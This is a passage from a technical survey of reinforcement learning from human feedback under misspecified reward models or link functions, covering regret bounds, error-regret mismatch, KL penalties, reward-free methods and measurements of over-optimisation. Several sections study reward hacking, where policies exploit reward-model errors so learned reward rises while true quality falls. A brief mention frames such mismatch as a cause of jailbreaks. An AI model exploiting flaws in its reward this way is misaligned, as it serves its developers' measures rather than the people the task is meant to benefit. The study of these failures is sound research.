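The margin condition is also restrictive. Two rewards that differ by less than half the margin on every response must have the same best responses. A compact class therefore contains only finitely many different rules for picking the best response, and the learner only has to identify the right one. A linear class with a continuous range of weights usually violates the condition. If one reward in the class ranks A first and another ranks B first, gradually changing the weights from one to the other must produce a tie for first place at some point.

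## What happens when the preference model or the reward class is wrong?

Nearly all the earlier guarantees, including Kang's constant bound, assume a correct reward class and a known link function. If either assumption fails, regret can grow in proportion to K.

### Error that more data does not remove

Suppose even the closest reward model in the learner's class misestimates every return by 0.1. At best, the learner finds this model and optimises it exactly. Term (ii) of the regret identity is then at most zero, but terms (i) and (iii) can each reach 0.1, so the learner can lose up to 0.2 per episode. For a general error ε, a regret bound of C√K becomes

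C√K + 2εK.

The first term comes from limited data and the second from the model class. With C = 10 and ε = 0.1, they are equal after 2,500 episodes. After a million episodes, the first term is 10,000 and the second is 200,000.

For example, suppose trajectory A has a return of 1.00 and trajectory B a return of 0.85, but the closest model estimates them at 0.90 and 0.95. The learner always plays B and loses 0.15 per episode. If the model instead overestimates both returns by 0.1, the learner plays A and loses nothing, so the linear term is a worst case. The loss can also exceed 0.2 per episode, because maximum likelihood selects the model that best predicts the comparisons in the data, and this model may be much further off on other trajectories.

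Learning from comparisons removes errors caused by misspecifying the part of the reward that depends only on the prompt. *Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) studies a learner that sees numerical rewards, which include an arbitrary amount of this kind. Suppose responses A and B have rewards 10 and 9, and the class has two models. One predicts 1 and 0, which is the right difference but the wrong level. The other predicts 5 and 6. However much data it has, a learner that fits the rewards themselves picks the second model, because its predictions are closer to 10 and 9, even though it ranks B first. A learner that fits the difference between the two rewards picks the first model.

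Fitting differences has a drawback when the class is correct, because the learner discards information about the level of the rewards. Lee and colleagues found that fitting the rewards themselves gave lower regret in a simulation where few pairs contained responses of different value. In an experiment with language-model responses, fitting differences gave lower regret once each prompt had at least 64 labelled responses. With 512 responses per prompt, it reduced regret by 10% to 24%, depending on which of three reward models supplied the labels.

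### Several imperfect sources

The people or models that provide comparisons may deviate from the true preferences. *Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning from Multi-Source Imperfect Preferences*, from March 2026, analyses M sources that all label the same pair of trajectories in each episode, one from the learner's policy and one from a fixed reference policy. The main assumption is that each source's preference probabilities deviate from the ideal ones by at most ω in total over K episodes.

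Regret here is the shortfall in the probability of beating the reference policy, so it can't exceed K. Up to logarithms and factors for the number of features, the paper's algorithm, RL-MSIP, has regret of at most

√(K/M) + ω

when the transitions are known. The paper also proves that every algorithm has regret of at least order max(√(K/M), ω) on some problem, up to the limit of K. A learner that pools all labels as if they were unbiased can do much worse. On some problems, its regret is at least of order min(ω√K, K).

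The table shows these formulas for K = 10,000 and M = 4, without constants.

| Total deviation ω | Average deviation per episode | Lower bound for any learner | Upper bound for RL-MSIP | Lower bound for naive pooling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 percentage points | 50 | 60 | 1,000 |
| 500 | 5 percentage points | 500 | 550 | 10,000 |

More sources help much only when ω is small. Going from 4 to 100 sources lowers the upper bound from 60 to 20 in the first row, but only from 550 to 510 in the second. The two parts of the bound are equal at ω = √(K/M), which is 50 for four sources.

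A simple example shows why no learner can avoid the ω term. Suppose there are two actions, and the better one beats the reference policy 55% of the time while the other does so 50% of the time. Every source answers by flipping a fair coin, so the labels contain no information about which action is better. The sources deviate by 5 percentage points when the learner plays the better action and not at all otherwise, so ω = 500 is enough for 10,000 episodes. Averaged over the two possibilities for which action is better, any learner picks the wrong action half the time and incurs an expected regret of 250, no matter how many sources it has.

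Naive pooling fails because its confidence set allows only for random noise. A systematic deviation can push the true preferences outside the set, and the optimistic algorithm then keeps choosing the wrong policy. A wrong label does the most damage on an unfamiliar pair, where a single comparison strongly influences the estimate. RL-MSIP therefore gives less weight to comparisons whose outcome was very uncertain when it collected them.

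The algorithm needs an upper limit on ω in advance. If the true total deviation exceeds this limit, only the trivial bound K is guaranteed. Setting the limit to √(K/M) preserves the √(K/M) rate when the sources are accurate enough, but gives no guarantee better than K at ω = 500 in the example.

If the learner also has to estimate the transitions, the bound gains a term of order √(H²d³K), where d is now the number of transition features. Extra sources don't reduce this term because they label the same trajectories. For d = H = 10 and K = 10,000, the term is about 32,000, which is more than the largest possible regret.

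Persistent bias remains a problem under this result. If every source favours a confident tone by the same amount in each episode, ω grows in proportion to K, and so does the bound. Even when regret is low, the loss in return may be large, because the reference policy may be a weak opponent.

### Low average error with high regret

A reward model can be accurate on nearly all its training data and still lead to a very bad policy. Fluri, Lang and colleagues (2025) call this an error-regret mismatch in *The Perils of Optimizing Learned Reward Functions*. They measure the reward model's average error under the training distribution as a fraction of the reward range, and scale regret from 0 for the best policy to 1 for the worst. They call a training distribution "safe" if every reward model with average error at most ε leads to a policy with regret below a chosen limit L.

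The construction needs a policy with regret of at least L whose states and actions have total probability below ε in the training data. The learned reward is very high on these states and actions and equals the true reward everywhere else. For example, suppose a harmful style of answer makes up 1 in 1,000 training responses. Its true reward is 0, while the best normal answer has reward 0.9. If the reward model assigns the harmful style a reward of 1 and is correct on everything else, its average error is only 0.001. But a policy that maximises the learned reward always answers in the harmful style, so its regret is 0.9.

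If there are enough distinct ways to behave badly, no training distribution is safe. Among 100 harmful styles that don't overlap, at least one makes up at most 1% of the training distribution, however the developer collects the data. A learned reward with an average error of 0.01 can then still lead to a policy that always uses this style. Fluri and colleagues suggest that this could partly explain jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to give answers its developers tried to prevent.

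These results concern the worst reward model compatible with the error limit, and don't show that training is likely to produce it. The same work also shows that a training distribution is safe for a small enough ε if it gives every state and action some probability. However, the required ε can be tiny. With 1,000 equally common responses to a single prompt and L = 0.1, the paper's condition requires an average error below about 0.00007. With a million responses, the limit is 1,000 times smaller. This condition is at most a factor of √2 stricter than necessary.

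### What coverage and a KL penalty restore

A KL penalty that keeps the policy close to a reference policy does not remove the problem alone. Suppose the reference policy gives a harmful answer once in a million responses, all other answers have reward 1, and the penalty weight β is 0.1. If the reward model assigns the harmful answer a reward of 2.84 instead of 0, the best penalised policy gives that answer 99% of the time, even though the reward model's average error on responses from the reference policy is below 0.000003. Fluri and colleagues prove more generally that, for every prompt, a sufficiently unlikely response with low true reward is enough to make the data unsafe, even with the penalty.

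The example depends on a learned reward outside the true range. If the developer limits learned rewards to between 0 and 1, the best penalised policy can raise any response's probability by at most a factor of e^(1/β). For β = 0.1, the harmful answer appears at most 2.2% of the time. The average error under the new policy is at most e^(1/β) times the average error on the reference policy's responses. This factor grows exponentially as the penalty weakens, so the guarantee is useful mainly with a strong penalty. Fluri and colleagues guarantee that, with exact optimisation and small enough error, the penalised policy beats the reference policy, provided the reference policy is not already optimal for the penalised objective. They do not guarantee that it comes close to the best policy.

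One can instead measure how far the policy has moved from the training data. In February 2026, Tang, Chen and He (2026), in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation*, bounded the difference between a policy's measured score and its true penalised value. They split it into three parts:

- Sampling error comes from evaluating the policy on n prompts with m responses each.
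- Reward-shift error comes from using the reward model on responses unlike those it learned from.
- Clipping error comes from limiting the log-probability ratios in the KL penalty to between −c and c, which developers do to avoid extreme values.

For a fixed policy and rewards between 0 and 1, the sampling error is at most

(1 + 2βc) × [√(log(4/δ)/(2n)) + √(log(4/δ)/(2nm))].

With β = 0.1, c = 5, n = 10,000, m = 4 and δ = 0.05, this is 0.044. Extra responses per prompt reduce only the second square root, so at some point the learner needs more prompts. A policy trained on the same prompts needs another term for the range of policies that training could produce.

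The reward-shift error is at most

√(E[w²]) × √(E[(r̂ − r)²]),

where both averages are over the reward model's training data and w is the factor by which the policy makes a prompt–response pair more common than it was there. The proof writes the average error under the new policy as E[w(r̂ − r)] and applies Cauchy–Schwarz. If the policy concentrates evenly on a quarter of the responses in the data, the first factor is 2. If it concentrates on 1% of them, the factor is 10. With a root-mean-square reward error of 0.1, the bounds are 0.2 and 1.0, and the second is as large as the whole reward range.

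In the harmful-answer example, the policy always gives an answer that makes up 1 in 1,000 training responses, so the bound's first factor is √1,000, or 31.6. The root-mean-square reward error is √0.001, or 0.0316. Their product is exactly 1, matching the amount by which the reward model overestimates the policy's value. Coverage restores a guarantee, but the guarantee is useful only if the reward error falls as fast as the first factor grows. More prompts and responses reduce only the sampling error. Tang and colleagues also point out that a developer usually can't compute the reward error in this bound from preference labels.

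A developer can also choose where to collect new labels. *How to post-train on a surrogate* (October 2026) bounds penalised regret using the variance of the reward error on the labelled data and a coverage factor, which can be arbitrarily large even when rewards are bounded. The paper therefore derives a distribution for new labels that minimises an upper bound on regret over all the rewards the developer considers possible. The guarantee depends on the true reward being among them.

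### Learning without a reward model

If the class of reward models may be wrong, one option is not to fit a reward model at all. Zhang and Ying (2025), in *Zeroth-Order Policy Gradient for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback without Reward Inference*, estimate directly how the value changes when the policy's parameters change. Each update of their algorithm, ZPG, works as follows:

1. The learner shifts all its parameters a short distance in a random direction.
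2. It runs the original and the shifted policy to produce n pairs of trajectories.
3. M people compare each pair, and the learner uses the inverse of the link function to turn the share who prefer the shifted policy's trajectory into a difference in returns.
4. It averages these differences over the n pairs and moves the parameters in the random direction, or in the opposite direction if the average is negative. Larger differences lead to larger moves.

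Unlike DPO, this method works when transitions are random, but it still requires a known link function. It also needs many people to judge each pair. Because the inverse link is nonlinear, random error in the observed share of people who prefer one option biases the estimated reward difference, and comparing more pairs doesn't remove this bias.

The guarantee concerns stationary policies, meaning those that no small change of parameters can noticeably improve. Such a policy may be far from the best one, so this is not a regret bound. With d policy parameters, reaching an expected squared gradient length of ε takes about

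d⁸H³/ε⁵

labels, leaving out logarithms and constants. Halving ε takes 32 times as many. The omitted constants include the steepness of the inverse link, which for the logistic function is the curvature constant κ. Dropping the reward model therefore doesn't remove the exponential dependence on the range of returns.

Zhang and Ying tested ZPG in a small grid world with random transitions. Each algorithm collected 1,000 pairs between updates, and 1,000 simulated people compared each pair. ZPG reached a return of 1.94, against 1.80 for PPO with a learned reward model and 1.71 for online DPO (each ±0.09). ZPG's advantage over PPO is modest, given that each update used a million labels.

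### Learning without a known link function

The wrong link function can change which policy looks best, even if people are always more likely to prefer the higher return. Suppose three trajectories have returns 0, 1 and 4, and a person prefers the better of two with probability 0.5 plus a tenth of the difference in their returns. The trajectories with returns 1 and 4 then beat the worst one 60% and 90% of the time. A learner that assumes the Bradley–Terry model and sees only these comparisons estimates their returns at 0.41 and 2.20 above the worst. A policy that gets the best trajectory 22% of the time and the worst otherwise has a true value of 0.88 but an estimated value of 0.48. The learner chooses it over the policy that always earns 1, and loses 0.12 per episode.

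Zhang and Ying (2025) use only the direction of preferences in a later algorithm, Sign-SZPO. They assume that the link function is smooth, symmetric and increasing, with a positive slope at zero. The learner again shifts its parameters in a random direction and compares the two policies, but now by majority vote. It moves in the random direction if the shifted policy wins and in the opposite direction if it loses, and the step size doesn't depend on the margin.

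When outcomes are random, most single comparisons can favour the worse policy, as in the earlier example of a policy that earns 10 with probability 30%. In the theory, each person therefore compares the average returns of two batches of trajectories, because averages are closer to the policies' values than single returns are. With b trajectories per batch, the person may still fail to distinguish policies whose values differ by less than about H/√b.

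The two methods require different kinds of data. The table shows what their rates imply for d = H = 10 and a gradient length of about 0.3, ignoring constants and logarithmic factors.

| Method | Link function | Preference labels | Trajectories |
|---|---|---|---|
| ZPG | Known | 10^16 | 2 × 10^10 |
| Sign-SZPO | Unknown | 10^7 | 2 × 10^13 |

Sign-SZPO needs far fewer labels, but each one requires a person to compare two batches of a million trajectories. Zhang and Ying acknowledge that people may not be able to judge large batches accurately.

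Their experiments instead used one pair of single trajectories per update. They simulated preferences for two robots, HalfCheetah and Hopper, with either a logistic or a linear link function. All the other methods in the table assumed a logistic link function.

| Method | HalfCheetah, logistic | HalfCheetah, linear | Hopper, logistic | Hopper, linear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward model and PPO | 9 | −37 | 195 | 195 |
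| Online DPO | 537 | 305 | 1,250 | 1,213 |
| ZPG | 1,734 | 1,346 | 3,079 | 2,831 |
| Sign-SZPO | 1,589 | 1,542 | 3,055 | 3,006 |

With the wrong link function, ZPG's return fell by 388 on HalfCheetah and 248 on Hopper, while Sign-SZPO's fell by about 50 on each. The robots' transitions are mostly deterministic, so the experiments barely test the case in which the theory requires large batches.

For language models, *Semiparametric Preference Optimization* (Kallus, 2025) does not assume a known link function, but it still penalises departures from the reference policy. With a KL penalty, the identity behind DPO implies that preferences depend on the policy only through one number per pair of responses, so the learner can fit the policy without assuming how this number becomes a probability. The convergence guarantees hold for any link function, but they assume that the policy class contains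 the policy that maximises reward minus the penalty.

### Measurements of true reward falling

When a learner optimises a reward model too far, the learned reward can keep rising while the true reward falls. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three responses of true quality 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4. The learned reward also counts an irrelevant feature, so the responses score 0.62, 0.48 and 0.64, and the worst one ranks first. The table adds starting probabilities of 49%, 49% and 2%, and shows the best penalised policy for several values of β.

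| Penalty weight β | Learned reward | True quality |
|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | 0.55 | 0.74 |
| 0.05 | 0.61 | 0.86 |
| 0.01 | 0.62 | 0.78 |
| 0.005 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 0.001 | 0.64 | 0.40 |

As the penalty weakens, the policy at first shifts mainly from the second response to the first, a pair the reward model ranks correctly. As the penalty weakens further, the policy shifts to the rare response that the reward model overrates.

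*Rubric Dropout* (August 2026) reports a similar curve for a language model trained on medical questions. The training reward came from a rubric, a list of criteria for a good answer, and a separate gold score measured quality on a different set of questions. Both rose until about step 240, when the gold score peaked at 31.2%. By step 600, the training reward had reached 72%, while the gold score had dropped to about 28%. On science questions, the gold score fell 22 points from its peak.

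*Better Call Reward* (2026) reports a legal-reasoning experiment from October 2026 in which accuracy fell from the start of the measurements. Between steps 15 and 45, the training reward rose from −0.35 to −0.09, while accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% to 33%. At the end of training, accuracy on a set of 320 questions was 43 points lower than before. The answers had also become longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

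The logged KL divergence at step 45 was only about 0.007. If this were the divergence between whole responses on the held-out questions, Pinsker's inequality would limit the change in expected accuracy between the two checkpoints to about 8 points. But the logged value comes from the training questions and may be an average per token, and the small test set adds noise. Comparing the result with the theory requires the divergence for whole responses, which can be large even when the per-token value is small.

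The robot experiments are closer to the theory because the reward model was trained on comparisons. When PPO optimised the policy against this model, the learned reward rose while the true return fell below that of the starting policy, even when the assumed link function was correct. Over-optimisation can therefore happen without a wrong link function, and limited data may be enough to cause it.

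These results agree with the theory in direction but do not confirm the size of its bounds. The bounds allow true reward to fall when a policy moves away from its training data, but do not imply that it will. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that true reward can also rise throughout, fall immediately, or fall and then recover. The outcome depends on whether the reward model's errors favour the responses that optimisation makes more common.

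The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that repeatedly retraining the reward model on labels collected during training slows over-optimisation, but each round helps less than the last. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026), each update initially corrected a reward model trained only on numerical scores, but the model became over-optimised within 200 steps in every round. A reward model that also learned from an expert's written feedback was more robust.

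If the true reward is in the learner's class, online theory limits how often new data can reveal a large overestimate. Repeated over-optimisation could mean that the class is wrong, or that it is so large that a few rounds of labels are not enough. Existing measurements do not distinguish these explanations.
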